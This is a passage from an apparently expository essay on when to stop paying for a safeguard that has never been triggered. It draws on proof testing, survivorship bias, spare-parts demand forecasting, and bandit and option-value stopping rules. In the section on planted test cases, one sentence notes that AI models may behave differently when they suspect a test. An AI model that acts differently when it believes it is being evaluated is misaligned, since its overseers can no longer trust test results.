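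Repeating a search also helps if its misses are independent. The confidence after the first search becomes the prior for the second, so two searches that find nothing, each with a sensitivity of 0.53, raise confidence from 90 to almost 98 percent. But a rat that avoids traps will avoid them the second time too, and in that case repeating the search adds very little. Ramsey and colleagues suggest combining methods, including cameras and DNA traces, which don't require the animal to touch anything.

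The formula applies equally well to a crack in a pipe or an intruder in a computer network. Using it requires knowing the search's sensitivity, which a search that finds nothing doesn't reveal. Ecologists measure sensitivity in detection experiments, which record how often people find a weed for a given amount of searching. Sensitivity also depends on how much there is to find, so Ramsey and colleagues usually calculate it for a single occupied patch of ground. A figure based on a thriving population would greatly overstate the chance of finding the last few survivors.

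### A safeguard that has already failed

The site's own safeguard may have failed without anyone noticing. If it broke six years ago and has not been needed since, the record looks the same as if it had worked all along. Britain's Health and Safety Executive explains in *Proof Testing of Safety Instrumented Systems in the Onshore Chemical / Specialist Industry* that the probability of a hidden fault rises until someone finds and repairs it. Engineers therefore run proof tests, which operate the device at regular intervals to see whether it still works.

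Suppose dangerous faults occur at a constant rate of λ a year, and a test every τ years finds all of them. Just after a test and any repair, the probability that the device is out of action is zero. It climbs almost in a straight line to about λτ just before the next test. The average, which is also the average probability of failure on demand, is therefore about

λτ / 2.

This is the low-demand approximation. It holds if λτ is below about 0.1 and triggers are too rare to reveal many faults. By convention, low demand means at most one trigger a year.

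In an illustrative example from HSE, a shut-off valve has 0.016 dangerous faults a year, and the operator can test it fully only during a plant shutdown every four years. The valve's average probability of failure is 0.016 × 4 / 2, or 0.032. The operator can also move the valve partway every three months without stopping the plant. This partial test finds a stuck valve or a faulty solenoid, which together account for 0.009 faults a year, but it misses the other 0.007. Testing sixteen times as often therefore only about halves the average probability of failure, to 0.015, because every partial test misses the same faults.

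Lundteigen and Rausand point out in *Calculation of PFD using RBD* that this average is also the share of time the device is out of action. For the valve with no partial tests, 0.032 averages out to 47 days every four years. But in about 94 percent of four-year periods the valve has no fault, and in the rest it is useless for about two years on average.

Some faults don't show up in any test. HSE notes that nobody can test a canister of explosion-suppressing powder without destroying it, and that other tests would expose workers to toxic or flammable materials. Lundteigen (2007) calls faults that only a real demand reveals "test independent failures". Rausand and Lundteigen write in *Imperfect Proof-Testing* that these faults can stay hidden for the system's whole life unless a real demand occurs or a complete overhaul removes them. If 0.002 of the valve's 0.016 faults a year were of this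 kind, the chance that one was present after 20 years would be 4 percent. That is more than the 3.2 percent HSE calculates for all the valve's faults by assuming that the full test reveals every one.

Hokstad's *Demand rate and risk reduction for safety instrumented systems* models how often safety devices fail and treats each real demand as a test. A safeguard that has gone ten years without a trigger has had no such test. The quiet decade suggests that triggers are rare, but the safeguard may also have failed without anyone noticing. Suppose it develops dangerous faults at a rate of 0.05 a year and the engineers have never done a trial run. The chance that it has failed by now is 39 percent. Allowing for that chance lowers its effectiveness from 0.8 to 0.49 and raises the break-even rate from one trigger in 40 years to one in 24.

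The obvious response is to test the measure with a trial run, which costs 50,000 dollars. After ten quiet years, the engineers estimated a trigger rate of 3.5 percent. At that rate, the trial run and any necessary repair would avert more than 500,000 dollars of expected loss in the following year.

Drills do the same for measures that depend on people and several systems. In Jahanian's model, a function such as evacuating a tunnel succeeds only if every subsystem it relies on is available. If five subsystems each work 97 percent of the time, independently of one another, all five work at once only 86 percent of the time. Testing subsystems separately can also miss faults in the connections between them, such as an alarm that rings in a room where nobody is on duty.

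### Near misses and planted cases

If the event itself never happens, its precursors may. The rate of triggers that begin with a given precursor is

rate of the precursor × chance that it develops into a trigger.

Suppose the site has had 20 pressure surges in ten years, and none escalated enough to trigger the safeguard. Counting these surges barely improves the estimate of how often the safeguard would be triggered. After 20 harmless surges, the upper bound on the chance that a surge escalates is 14 percent. At two surges a year, that gives an upper bound of 0.28 triggers a year, only slightly below the 0.3 from ten years without a trigger.

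Near misses therefore help only if someone can separately study the second factor, the chance that a surge escalates. Engineers might produce 300 surges on a test rig. If none escalates, the upper bound on that chance falls to 1 percent, and the bound on triggers from surges falls to about 0.02 a year, which is below the site's break-even rate. Reaching the same bound without the rig would have taken 150 quiet years.

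The calculation covers only triggers that begin with a surge, so it doesn't apply to an earthquake. It also fails if surges on the rig are milder than real ones. The count of near misses also depends on who reports them. If a manager starts rewarding reports, the count may double even though the plant's safety hasn't changed.

Precursors are least reliable when an opponent is involved. Sweijs and Bertolini say researchers have used troop movements as a sign that a country intends to attack, partly because these movements are easy to observe. But governments also move troops to defend themselves, and public threats may be bluffs. More specific signs are more reliable. In early 2022, American intelligence correctly concluded that Russia meant to invade Ukraine because medical equipment and other support had arrived alongside the combat forces.

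The site can measure detection directly by planting cases. It could send 20 people over the fence at night without warning the guards. If the guards notice two, their sensitivity is about 10 percent, and a log with no break-ins is weak evidence that none happened. If they notice all 20, their sensitivity is at least 86 percent with 95 percent confidence, and the upper bound on undeterred break-ins after ten years is 0.35 a year. However, the planted intruders may be clumsier than real ones, or the guards may hear about the test and pay more attention that week, much as AI models may behave differently when they suspect a test.

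### Catastrophes that leave no observers

Some events cannot appear in any record because they would leave nobody to read it. Ćirković, Sandberg and Bostrom (2010) argue in *Anthropic Shadow* that this leads people to underestimate the probability of such events. In their example, an enormous volcanic eruption has a 50 percent chance of occurring in a million years, and humanity has a 10 percent chance of surviving it. Of 1,000 such planets, 500 would have no eruption, and 50 would have one that humanity survived. Only 50 of the 550 surviving populations, or 9 percent, would find an eruption in their past, although the true probability of 50 percent is 5.5 times as high. If nobody could survive an eruption, no population would find one in its past, and Ćirković and colleagues conclude that history would then give no grounds for confidence in any estimate.

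One suggested way to reduce the bias is to extrapolate from smaller events. For instance, the sizes of small asteroid craters give some idea of how often large asteroids strike, and craters on other planets and moons can be used to check the estimate. This method treats small impacts as precursors, so it depends on large ones following the same pattern.

The main objection is that survival is evidence of low risk. Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, accepts that survivors of a dangerous history will tend to find too few catastrophes in it, but points out that such histories also leave fewer survivors. Suppose nobody survives an eruption, and the chance of an eruption in any million-year period is 50 percent on dangerous planets and 1 percent on safe ones. Out of 1,000 planets of each kind, about one dangerous planet and 904 safe ones will still have inhabitants after ten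 million years. Those inhabitants can be almost certain that their planet is safe, even though none of them could have found an eruption in its past. Thomas shows that the two effects cancel, so over a long history the observed frequency is a good guide to the true rate.

Thomas also imagines a Martian who studies the Earth's history and would have existed whatever happened here. The Martian can conclude from the absence of fatal eruptions that they are rare, and a human with the same facts has no reason to conclude otherwise.

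The disagreement is about whether people may treat their own existence as evidence. The forum post *Against Anthropic Shadow* argues that they may, using a game of Russian roulette. A player picks at random between two guns, one that fires 999 times in 1,000 and one that fires once in 1,000, then pulls the trigger and lives. Players who keep the same gun for a second round survive both rounds about half the time, compared with about once in 1,000 for players who switch. Yet a player who considers survival uninformative would have no reason to prefer either gun for the second round.

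According to the post, the original argument works only if there are a great many inhabited planets and people compare themselves only with observers at the same stage of history. Some such observers would exist whether catastrophes were common or rare, so being one of them would reveal nothing about the rate. A commenter replied that the calculation should start from the fact of survival, since nobody can observe a world without observers. Garisto (2020), in *How to Select Observers*, likewise finds that these effects depend heavily on the assumptions. They generally appear if one imagines picking an observer from a set of worlds, but not if the observer is simply in one. For practical decisions the roulette argument seems stronger, because a player who ignores having survived the first round would switch guns for a trivial reward and then almost certainly die in the second.

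Even those who take the bias seriously may find it small. In *An upper bound for the background rate of human extinction*, Snyder-Beattie, Ord and Bonsall (2019) start from the 200,000 years that humans have survived. If the yearly rate of natural extinction were above 1 in 14,000, humans would have had less than a one in a million chance of surviving that long. To allow for the bias, they then assume that humans needed time to become capable of studying their own past, and recalculate the bound given that humans did so. If that step could happen by chance at any time, the bound hardly changes, even if the step takes billions of years on average. This is because, under a high extinction rate, the few populations that took the step would have done so early and would find only a short history behind them. The bound fails only if the step takes a fixed time of nearly 200,000 years, which Snyder-Beattie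 and colleagues consider implausible. Thomas argues that the bound should hold even in that case, because surviving until the step is also evidence of a low rate. None of this applies to dangers that earlier humans did not face, such as nuclear war.

Few safeguards protect against the end of humanity, but a more ordinary survivorship bias affects many records. Thomas gives the example of a researcher who seeks out ten centenarians on a Mediterranean diet and finds that none has had a fatal heart attack. This is no evidence for the diet, because the researcher chose people who had survived. It would be good evidence if the researcher had chosen them at random when they were young. Similarly, if half of all serious accidents at chemical plants close the plant for good, an insurer who pools the records of plants now in operation will find about half the true accident rate. To correct this, the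 insurer has to start from a list of the plants that were open ten years ago.

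## What can be borrowed from forecasting rare demand for spare parts?

The industrial site has a record of zeros for one safeguard, while a firm that keeps spare parts has such records for thousands. The firm may keep a replacement pump unused for years because production would stop without one if the pump in service broke. Eventually someone has to decide whether the part is dead stock. In *Intermittent demand*, Teunter, Syntetos and Babai (2011) cite a large petrochemical company where 54 percent of the stocked parts had seen no demand for five years, and the US Department of Defense, which held 1.5 billion dollars' worth of parts with no demand at all.

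Forecasters call demand intermittent when it comes at irregular intervals, with periods of no demand in between. They can test their methods on thousands of parts at once, so they have evidence about which methods work, while the owner of a single safeguard has no comparable evidence.

### Croston's method

The ordinary way to forecast sales is exponential smoothing, which moves the old estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new observation. It works badly when most observations are zero. Suppose a firm needs one pump exactly every 20 months, so true demand averages 0.05 a month. With a fraction of 0.1, the forecast is 0.114 just after a demand and falls to 0.015 just before the next. Firms usually reorder just after a demand, when the forecast is more than twice the true average.

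In 1972 J. D. Croston proposed smoothing two quantities separately, the size of each demand and the interval between demands. His method has four steps:

1. In a month without demand, change nothing.
2. In a month with demand, move the estimated size a fraction α of the way towards the new size.
3. Move the estimated interval a fraction β of the way towards the time since the previous demand.
4. Divide the estimated size by the estimated interval to get the forecast per month.

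Suppose the estimated order size is 2 units, the estimated interval between orders is 20 months, both fractions are 0.1, and an order for 4 units arrives after 30 months. The size estimate rises to 2.2 units and the interval estimate to 21 months, so the forecast rises from 0.100 to 0.105 units a month. Widely used planning software, including SAP, offers the method.

The forecasts are too high on average because the average of a ratio differs from the ratio of the averages. If the true interval is 20 months, a smoothed estimate that is 10 half the time and 30 the other half is right on average. But for a part needed one unit at a time, the forecasts are 1/10 and 1/30 a month, which average 0.067 instead of 0.05. Syntetos and Boylan (2005), in *The accuracy of intermittent demand estimates*, tested a correction on 3,000 series from the automotive industry. It multiplies the forecast by 1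 − β/2, so a β of 0.2 lowers it by 10 percent.

Step 1 has the more serious defect for someone deciding when to stop. If demand ends for good, the method never updates again, and the forecast stays where the last order left it. *Forecasting Intermittent Demand by Hyperbolic-Exponential Smoothing* (Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues, 2013) describes an inventory company that worked around this by forecasting zero for any part without demand for two years. A part with a steady 5 percent chance of demand each month has a 29 percent chance of going two years without any, so the rule would forecast zero demand for many parts that customers still need.

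### Updating in every period

Teunter and colleagues replaced the interval with the probability of demand, which a firm can update every month. In a month with demand, the estimated probability p moves a fraction β of the way towards 1. In a month without demand it moves the same fraction towards 0, so that

new p = (1 − β) × old p.

The forecast is p times the estimated size, and the size estimate still changes only when a demand occurs. The forecast for a part that has become obsolete now falls.

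In the table, each method starts at a probability of 0.05 a month. The table also includes the Gamma–Poisson estimate, a / (b + t), which starts from an imaginary record of one event in 20 months.

| Months without demand | Croston | Teunter–Syntetos–Babai, β = 0.05 | Gamma–Poisson, a = 1, b = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 12 | 0.05 | 0.027 | 0.031 |
| 60 | 0.05 | 0.0023 | 0.0125 |
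| 120 | 0.05 | 0.0001 | 0.0071 |

After five years, the highest estimate is about 22 times the lowest. Much of that gap comes from the choice of β. Babai, Syntetos and Teunter (2014) point out in *Intermittent demand forecasting* that a method that updates every month needs a much smaller β than one that updates only at each demand. To adapt at the same speed, its β should be roughly Croston's β times the probability of demand. Croston recommended values between 0.05 and 0.2, which for this part correspond to 0.0025 to 0.01. A β of 0.05 corresponds to a Croston β of 1, which would ignore every interval except the latest. With a β of 0.01, the estimate after 60 months without demand would be 0.027, more than twice the Gamma–Poisson figure.

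The Bayesian estimate is just as adjustable. Prestwich and colleagues derive a forecast from Laplace's idea of adding imaginary observations. With one imaginary demand, the forecast is the 0.0125 in the table. They then choose the number of imaginary demands so that the forecast has almost no bias while demand is steady. For a β of 0.1, they need 20 imaginary demands spread over 400 imaginary months, and the estimate after 60 months is still above 0.043.

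### What each method assumes about drift

The Gamma–Poisson estimate assumes that the rate never changes, so a quiet month from ten years ago counts as much as last month. Teunter and colleagues' method lets the rate drift and gives older months less weight. With a β of 0.05, an observation loses half its weight in about 13 months. Croston's method smooths past intervals as if the rate could drift, but ignores the current run of zeros until a demand ends it. In *Stochastic models underlying Croston's method for intermittent demand forecasting*, Shenstone and Hyndman (2003) showed that any statistical model that would justify the method conflicts with the properties of intermittent data, although its forecasts may still be useful.

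None of these methods allows for a rate that rises during a quiet spell. The textbook chapter *Count data and intermittent demand* describes a few customers who restock when they run out. The longer they have gone without ordering, the sooner they are likely to order. A machine that wears out also becomes more likely to fail as quiet months pass, so a forecast that falls each month moves in the wrong direction.

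Discounting the past can also mean two different things, and the Gamma–Poisson estimate shows the difference. One version starts with one imaginary event in 20 months. Each month, it shrinks both numbers by 5 percent and then adds the new month to the exposure. The exposure stays at 0.95 × 20 + 1 = 20 months, while the one event shrinks to 0.046 after 60 quiet months. The estimate is then 0.046/20, or 0.0023, which is exactly the Teunter–Syntetos–Babai figure. Their method therefore amounts to a Gamma–Poisson estimate in which past demand gradually loses all its weight.

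An analyst could instead keep the prior unchanged and discount only the record. The 60 quiet months then count as 19, and the estimate is 1/(20 + 19), or 0.026. The record never counts for more than 20 months, however long the quiet lasts, so the estimate never falls below 0.025.

After 60 months these two ways of discounting differ by a factor of 11. Letting the estimate decay towards zero suits spare parts, because firms retire old machines and demand for their parts rarely comes back. For a hazard, the usual reason to distrust an old record is that the risk may have risen or fallen since, so discounting should return the estimate to what the analyst would believe without the record.

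Discounting old years greatly affects how long the industrial site keeps paying. Without discounting, the engineer's estimate, which started from one imaginary trigger in 20 years, falls to the break-even rate of 2.5 percent after 20 quiet years. If old years lose 2 percent of their weight annually, this takes about 25 years. If they lose 5 percent, the estimate approaches 2.5 percent but never reaches it, so the site would keep paying forever.

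The site's own record is not enough to determine the right discount. Babai and colleagues chose the smoothing fractions separately for each part in a set of 5,000 from Britain's Royal Air Force. The average squared error was 13 to 15 percent higher than with the same fractions for every part, because individual parts had too little data. A safeguard that has never been triggered has even less data, so its owners have to base the discount on what they know about how fast the surroundings change.

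### Why a forecast of zero scores so well

Researchers often compare forecasts by their average absolute error, and a forecast of zero is hard to beat on that measure when demand is rare. Suppose a part has a 5 percent chance each month of a demand for one unit. A forecast of 0.05, the true average, misses by 0.05 in 95 percent of months and by 0.95 in the rest, for an average error of 0.095. A forecast of zero misses by 1 in 5 percent of months, for an average error of 0.05. Its error is lower because the median minimises absolute error, and the median is zero whenever demand occurs in fewer than half the months. Squared error only slightly favours the true average, which scores 0.0475 against 0.05 for a forecast of zero.

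Always forecasting zero can score best with real parts too. Babai and colleagues used the first 36 months of the Air Force records to start each method and the remaining 48 to test it. They divided each error by that of a forecaster who repeats the previous month's demand, so lower is better. Forecasting zero for every part in every month would have meant stocking nothing, yet it scored 0.87, compared with 1.49 for Croston's method and 1.40 for Teunter and colleagues' method.

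Newer models have the same problem. TimesFM-3, which Google released in August 2026, is a neural network with 330 million parameters that forecasts series it was not trained on. *Foundation or Formula?* (Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory, 2026) tested it on 800 simulated parts with demand in 30 percent of periods. The ranges below cover four lengths of history, and lower values are better.

| Forecast | Scaled absolute error | Scaled squared error (root) |
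|---|---|---|
| Always zero | 0.67–0.72 | 0.79–0.83 |
| TimesFM-3 | 0.68–0.78 | 0.77–0.81 |
| Average of the past | 0.92–0.98 | 0.69–0.74 |

TimesFM-3 reports the median as its forecast, which stayed close to zero. It therefore did well on absolute error, but a firm that followed it would have kept running out of stock. When Ebrahim and colleagues averaged the model's nine quantiles instead, its squared error was about the same as the plain average's. Their simulated demand had no pattern over time, which is the most favourable case for an average, so the model may do better where demand has a pattern.

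Teunter and Duncan (2009), in *Forecasting intermittent demand*, concluded from Air Force data that forecast error per period is the wrong measure for spare parts that are rarely needed. The alternative is to apply a stock policy to each forecast and measure the resulting shortages and inventory.

In *Accuracy Is Not Service*, Chin, Cheng and Gunawan (2026) tested 38 forecasting methods on the records of a company that supplies spare parts under contract. They replayed 20,330 orders, counting an order as filled only if every part in it was available. Methods with smaller absolute errors tended to fill fewer orders, with a rank correlation of −0.56. The most accurate method, a weighted moving average, filled 56 percent of orders, while Croston's method, which ranked 35th for accuracy, filled 86 percent.

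This reversal needs some qualification. Croston's forecasts ran high, and the firm would have held almost 50% more stock with them than with the moving average. When Chin and colleagues set each method's safety margin to minimise its costs, the correlation shrank to −0.28 and was no longer statistically significant. For retail goods, which had far fewer months without sales, the correlation was positive. So accuracy is a poor guide for rare demand mainly when it hides a bias towards zero, and a firm can correct much of that bias by choosing the safety margin that minimises its costs.

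*Bridging Forecast Accuracy and Inventory KPIs* (Fukuhara, Alabdallah and colleagues, 2026) found a similar but weaker pattern in 48 simulated scenarios for truck parts, each with two years of training data and one year of testing. Croston's method had an average absolute error of 0.52, while two machine-learning methods, XGBoost and random forests, both had 0.43. Stock costs were nevertheless 10 percent lower with Croston's method than with XGBoost, though only about 1 percent lower than with random forests. Costs therefore differed more between the two machine-learning methods, which had the same error, than between Croston's method and random forests.

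Lowering the forecast during quiet spells helps for some parts but not others. In simulations reported in *Intermittency and Obsolescence* (Prestwich, Tarim and colleagues, 2014), Teunter and colleagues' method was the most accurate when demand declined steadily. When demand stopped suddenly, it had the lowest squared error, but a method whose forecast falls in a straight line to zero had the lowest absolute error. Babai and colleagues then compared the inventories that each method would have required for real parts. Teunter and colleagues' method gave the best balance of stock and shortages for 469 car parts with falling demand, but Croston's method, which never lowers a forecast during a run of zeros, gave the best balance for 190 Air Force parts with falling demand.

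### The critical cost ratio and the insurance spare

Stock decisions need the probability that someone will want the part and the costs of being wrong. Suppose keeping one spare pump for a month costs 1,000 dollars in capital, storage and upkeep. A new pump takes a month to arrive, and being without one when it is needed costs 199,000 dollars more than having it. If p is the monthly probability of needing the pump, the spare is worth keeping when p × 199,000 exceeds (1 − p) × 1,000. In general, the firm should keep it if

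probability of needing it > holding cost / (holding cost + shortage cost).

For the pump, this critical ratio is 0.5 percent, or one demand in 200 months. With several units, the rule applies to each in turn, using the probability that demand will be high enough to require it. This is why *Forecasting the intermittent demand for slow-moving inventories*, which uses data on 1,046 car parts, evaluates models on the whole distribution of demand instead of a single figure.

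Engineers call a part like this an insurance spare. The critical ratio is another form of the break-even rate in the one-period test. The word "unlikely" can be misleading here, because by this ratio the firm should keep the spare even though it will most likely need no pumps next month or, if the monthly probability is 1 percent, over the next year.

A service target chosen without regard to costs can go wrong in the same way. Chin and colleagues tried stocking enough of each part to cover demand with 70 percent probability, and for 60.8 percent of the parts that meant stocking none. A 70 percent target makes sense if a shortage costs 2.3 times as much as holding the part. For the pump, a shortage costs 199 times as much, so the right target is 99.5 percent.

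With the starting probability of 5 percent a month, the firm would sell the pump at very different times depending on the forecasting method. Teunter and colleagues' method reaches the critical ratio after 45 months without demand if β is 0.05, and after 230 months if β is 0.01. The Gamma–Poisson estimate reaches it after 180 months, and Croston's method never reaches it.

Selling the pump too early does limited harm here, because the firm can buy another within a month. It would do much more harm if the manufacturer were about to close the production line.

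### The last order

When a part goes out of production, its users get one chance to stock up, called a last-time buy. Suppose a plant will run for another ten years and has gone 60 months without needing a replacement pump. Each unused pump wastes 100,000 dollars. Each pump it needs but doesn't have costs 1.9 million dollars, because the plant would have to rebuild its pipework to fit a different model. The firm should keep adding pumps to the order as long as the chance of needing the next one is above 100,000 / (100,000 + 1,900,000), or 5 percent.

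| Estimate after 60 quiet months | Expected demand in ten years | Pumps to order |
|---|---|---|
| Croston, 0.05 a month | 6.0 | 10 |
| Gamma–Poisson, 0.0125 | 1.5 | 5 |
| Teunter–Syntetos–Babai (β = 0.05), 0.0023 | 0.28 | 1 |

Even the lowest estimate justifies ordering one pump, since the chance of needing it is 24 percent. If the firm treated 0.0125 as the known rate, it would order four pumps. The Gamma–Poisson order is one pump larger because it allows for uncertainty about the rate. The true rate may well be higher, and the firm cannot correct the order after the line closes.

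### How far the comparison holds

Cancelling a safeguard is often more like placing the last order for a part than selling a pump. A site that dismisses a trained rescue crew may need two years to assemble another. If the site then learned that it was dangerous, with a 10 percent chance each year of needing the crew, its expected avoidable losses before a new crew was ready would be 8 million dollars.

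Triggers of the safety measure are also much rarer than demands for spare parts. The average interval between demands for the Air Force parts ranged from 4 to 24 months, while the site's break-even rate is one trigger in 40 years. The tests of forecasting methods used records with several events, so they give little reason to prefer one method for a record with none.

Most of these methods need at least one event before they can produce a forecast. Croston's method needs a demand size and an interval, and a new safeguard has neither. For parts with no demand in the first 36 months, Babai and colleagues assumed an interval of 36 months and a size of one unit. Those assumptions were reasonable for a test, but doing the same for a safeguard would mean adopting a prior without saying so. It is better to choose the prior openly or fit one to similar hazards.

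Accident losses also vary more in size than orders for parts. *Count data and intermittent demand* compares a part that sells one unit every 10 weeks with one that sells ten units every 100 weeks. Croston's method gives about 0.1 a week for both, although the second needs far more stock to meet an order. The chapter reports no commonly accepted method for such lumpy demand, and says that many firms stock up to the highest demand they have seen. Planning only for the worst accident on record would be dangerous, because a much worse one may be possible. An average of past losses has the same weakness.

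Keeping a spare pump does not make the working pump less likely to break, so the demand record means the same thing whether or not the firm holds stock, unlike the night guards' log. But demand for spare parts can also go unnoticed. *Why do zeroes happen?* (Svetunkov and Sroginis, 2025) warns that a shop records no sales of a product when its shelf is empty. A forecaster who mistakes those zeros for a lack of demand will underestimate demand.

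The most useful method to borrow may be forecasting from the installed base, which Fukuhara and colleagues describe. It uses the number, age and maintenance of the machines that need a part, rather than the run of zeros in the demand record. If a firm scraps nine of its ten machines, it can cut the forecast at once instead of waiting years for the demand record to show the change. The site can do the same with the sources of its triggers. Suppose most of the danger comes from 20 similar tanks of flammable liquid, and the site removes 15 of them. The engineers' estimate of 3.5 percent a year falls to about 0.9 percent, well below the break-even rate, without waiting for another quiet year. If the site adds tanks instead, the estimate should rise, even after a long record without a trigger.

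## When should one stop paying for a protective measure?

An estimate of the trigger rate becomes a stopping date once it goes into the one-period test. In the Gamma–Poisson model, the estimate after t quiet years is a/(b + t), where a and b are the imaginary triggers and imaginary years that make up the prior. The safeguard is worth its price as long as this estimate, multiplied by effectiveness and loss, exceeds the annual cost. Solving for the time at which the two are equal gives

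t* = a × effectiveness × loss / annual cost − b.

For the industrial site, the break-even interval (effectiveness × loss / cost) is 40 years. An engineer who starts from one imaginary trigger in 20 years should therefore stop paying after 40 − 20 = 20 quiet years. The table also includes the two engineers who start from the same average rate, one less sure of it and the other more sure, and the case where a trigger would cost ten times as much.

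| Prior | Stop after, if the loss is $50 million | Stop after, if the loss is $500 million |
|---|---|---|
| a = 0.5, b = 10 | 10 years | 190 years |
| a = 1, b = 20 | 20 years | 380 years |
| a = 2, b = 40 | 40 years | 760 years |

The site would need a clean record of 380 years, starting in the 1640s, to justify cancelling. For losses of that size, no one could collect a long enough record at a single site.

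Smaller errors matter too, because t* is the difference between two numbers of similar size. If the safeguard cost 1.25 million dollars a year instead of 1 million, the wait would fall from 20 years to 12. If it averted 60 percent of the loss instead of 80, the wait would fall to 10. A trigger has a larger effect than either change, because it adds 1 to a and therefore a full break-even interval to the wait, raising the total from 20 years to 60.

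Reaching the stopping date doesn't mean the site is safe. After 20 quiet years, the middle engineer should still think there is a 37 percent chance that the true rate is above break-even, and a 20 percent chance of a trigger within the next ten years. A trigger in that time would not show that cancelling was a mistake.

### A hazard that may not exist

The gamma prior assumes that triggers are possible and only their frequency is uncertain, but sometimes people doubt that the hazard exists at all. Suppose the engineers are 80 percent sure that two chemicals on the site can react violently. If they can, there will be 0.05 triggers a year on average, and if they can't, there will be none. The safeguard prevents 40 million dollars in losses per trigger, so it is worth 2 million a year if the hazard is real. It is therefore worth its price as long as the probability that the hazard is real exceeds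 50 percent.

The odds start at four to one and fall to 4 × e^(−0.05t) after t quiet years. They reach one to one after ln(4)/0.05, or about 28 years.

With a loss of 500 million dollars, the probability would have to fall to 5 percent, which takes 87 years, still a long time but far less than 380. Under this prior, the wait grows with the logarithm of the loss, while under the gamma prior it grows in proportion to the loss. The difference comes from hazards that are real but very rare. A rate of one trigger in 300 years would justify the safeguard against the larger loss, and 87 years without a trigger are hardly evidence against such a rate. The gamma prior allows for it, but the engineers who doubt the reaction have ruled it out. Their assumption may be reasonable for a chemical reaction, but it would be a poor one for floods, which can have almost any frequency.

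### When stopping also ends the record

These stopping dates are optimal if the site would see every trigger whether or not it pays, and if it could restart the safeguard immediately and for free. Each year's decision then doesn't affect later ones. The site can cancel after 20 years without a trigger, keep watching for one, and buy the safeguard again if one occurs.

Some measures are also the only way to notice the threat they protect against, so cancelling them ends the record of that threat as well as the protection. For instance, a monitoring system may stop thieves from copying trade secrets, and without it the site would lose sales and never learn why.

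Statisticians call this a one-armed bandit problem, after the slot machine. The player can keep a coin or put it into a machine whose payout is unknown. Only playing reveals anything about the payout, so a player who stops never has a reason to start again. It is therefore worth playing somewhat longer than the expected winnings alone would justify.

How much longer can be worked out for the hazard that may not exist. Suppose the site discounts future money at 5 percent a year. The first trigger would prove that the hazard is real, and the safeguard would from then on be worth 2 million dollars a year at a cost of 1 million. That surplus of 1 million a year is worth 20 million today. A trigger that occurs while the site is paying therefore brings two benefits, 40 million in averted loss and 20 million in knowledge. The site should keep paying as long as

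probability that the hazard is real × 0.05 × (40 + 20) > 1.

The two sides are equal at a probability of one third instead of one half, which takes about 42 quiet years to reach instead of 28. During the 14 years between, the safeguard costs more than the losses it can be expected to prevent, and the site pays the difference to gain information.

That extra payment makes sense only if the plant will run long enough to use the information. If the plant were due to close in two years, the site should stop paying close to the ordinary break-even point. The argument also fails if there is a cheaper way to detect triggers. Suppose a camera that records every trigger but stops none costs $100,000 a year. The site should pay for full protection for about 32 years without a trigger, keep only the camera until about year 72, and then pay for neither. If the camera records a trigger during the camera-only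 period, the site should buy the safeguard again.

### The cost of starting again

A protective measure is seldom easy to restart once it has been stopped. A newly trained rescue crew won't know the plant as well as the one it replaces. Permits lapse, and suppliers stop making parts.

The cost of restarting is easy to include if triggers are visible whether or not the site pays for the safeguard. After cancelling, the site would restart only when a trigger had shown the hazard to be real. That trigger would cost it the 40 million dollars that the safeguard would have averted, plus the price of restarting. If restarting costs 10 million, the site should treat the averted loss as 50 million, which raises the wait from 28 years to 36. If restarting costs more than 20 million, the site would never restart, because the safeguard would be worth only 20 million. The wait is then 42 years, the same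 as when the site cannot see triggers without paying.

Economists have a more general account of what an irreversible step gives up. In 1974 Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher considered whether to develop a natural area whose value was uncertain. Someone who develops it now can't use what they later learn about its value. Arrow and Fisher argued that the benefits of development should be reduced to allow for this, and called the reduction quasi-option value.

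Suppose the probability that the site's hazard is real has fallen to 45 percent. The safeguard is then worth 900,000 dollars a year and costs 1 million, so if the only choices were to keep it permanently or dismantle it permanently, the site should dismantle it. But next year a laboratory will finish a study that settles whether the chemicals react. Keeping the safeguard until then has a net cost of 100,000 dollars and gives the site a 45 percent chance of learning that the hazard is real, in which case the safeguard is worth 20 million. Discounted by a year, that chance is worth almost 8.6 million, so the site should wait. If the site could dismantle the safeguard now and rebuild it later for 2 million dollars, waiting would gain it only about 760,000.

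Quasi-option value is zero if nobody will learn anything new from the study, or if no result would change the decision. The size of the potential harm doesn't create quasi-option value either. Deaths from an explosion are irreversible, but the one-period test already includes them in the loss, so adding them to the option value would count them twice.

Waiting can remove options. *Choosing optimal trigger points for ex situ, in toto conservation* (Brown, Tambyah and colleagues, 2022) studies when to take every surviving animal of a species into captivity. Doing so immediately makes the species extinct in the wild, and the capture can go badly wrong. In 1924, government scientists in South Australia accidentally killed ten of the last 14 known toolache wallabies while trying to capture them. Delay can be just as harmful. Captive breeding of the Christmas Island pipistrelle, a bat, was proposed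 as early as 2006 but postponed for more research until July 2009, when nobody could find any bats to breed.

In Brown and colleagues' model, another year of protection in the wild gives managers one more chance to succeed and more evidence about whether the protection works, but the population shrinks in the meantime, which makes a rescue less valuable. They recommend setting the trigger point in advance, partly because political pressure makes it easy to delay the decision. But they also find that no fixed population size works as the trigger, because the right moment depends on how fast the population is declining and what the managers have learned. The owner of a safeguard could likewise write down the formula and its inputs instead of only a date. Then, if the plant later doubles its stock of chemicals, everyone can see how the date should change.

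### Paying for less protection

Suppose the site could also buy a basic version of the safeguard that costs 300,000 dollars a year and averts 40 percent of the loss, or 20 million dollars per trigger. It breaks even at one trigger every 67 years. Upgrading to the full version costs another 700,000 dollars a year and averts another 20 million per trigger, so the upgrade needs one trigger every 29 years to pay for itself.

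If the prior is one imaginary trigger in 20 years, the site should pay for the full version for nine quiet years and for the basic version until year 47. Someone who compared only the full version with nothing would drop both at year 20, which is 11 years too late for the upgrade and 27 years too early for the basic version. The general rule is to compare the cost of each part of a measure with the benefit that part adds.

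Protection can also be part-time. If four fifths of triggers come in the three hottest months, covering only those months costs 250,000 dollars and averts an average of 32 million dollars in losses for each trigger in the year. This is worthwhile as long as triggers come more often than once in 128 years. Covering the other nine months costs 750,000 dollars and averts an average of only 8 million per trigger, so it would take a trigger about every 11 years to justify covering them, and they were never worth covering. Where the purpose is deterrence, guards who come on random nights may put off nearly as many burglars as guards who come every night, provided the burglars can't learn the schedule.

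Reducing a measure in this way helps only if the first part of the money buys more protection than the last. If half the money bought half the protection, both halves would have the same break-even rate, so the site should keep both or neither.

### When to stop looking for a weed

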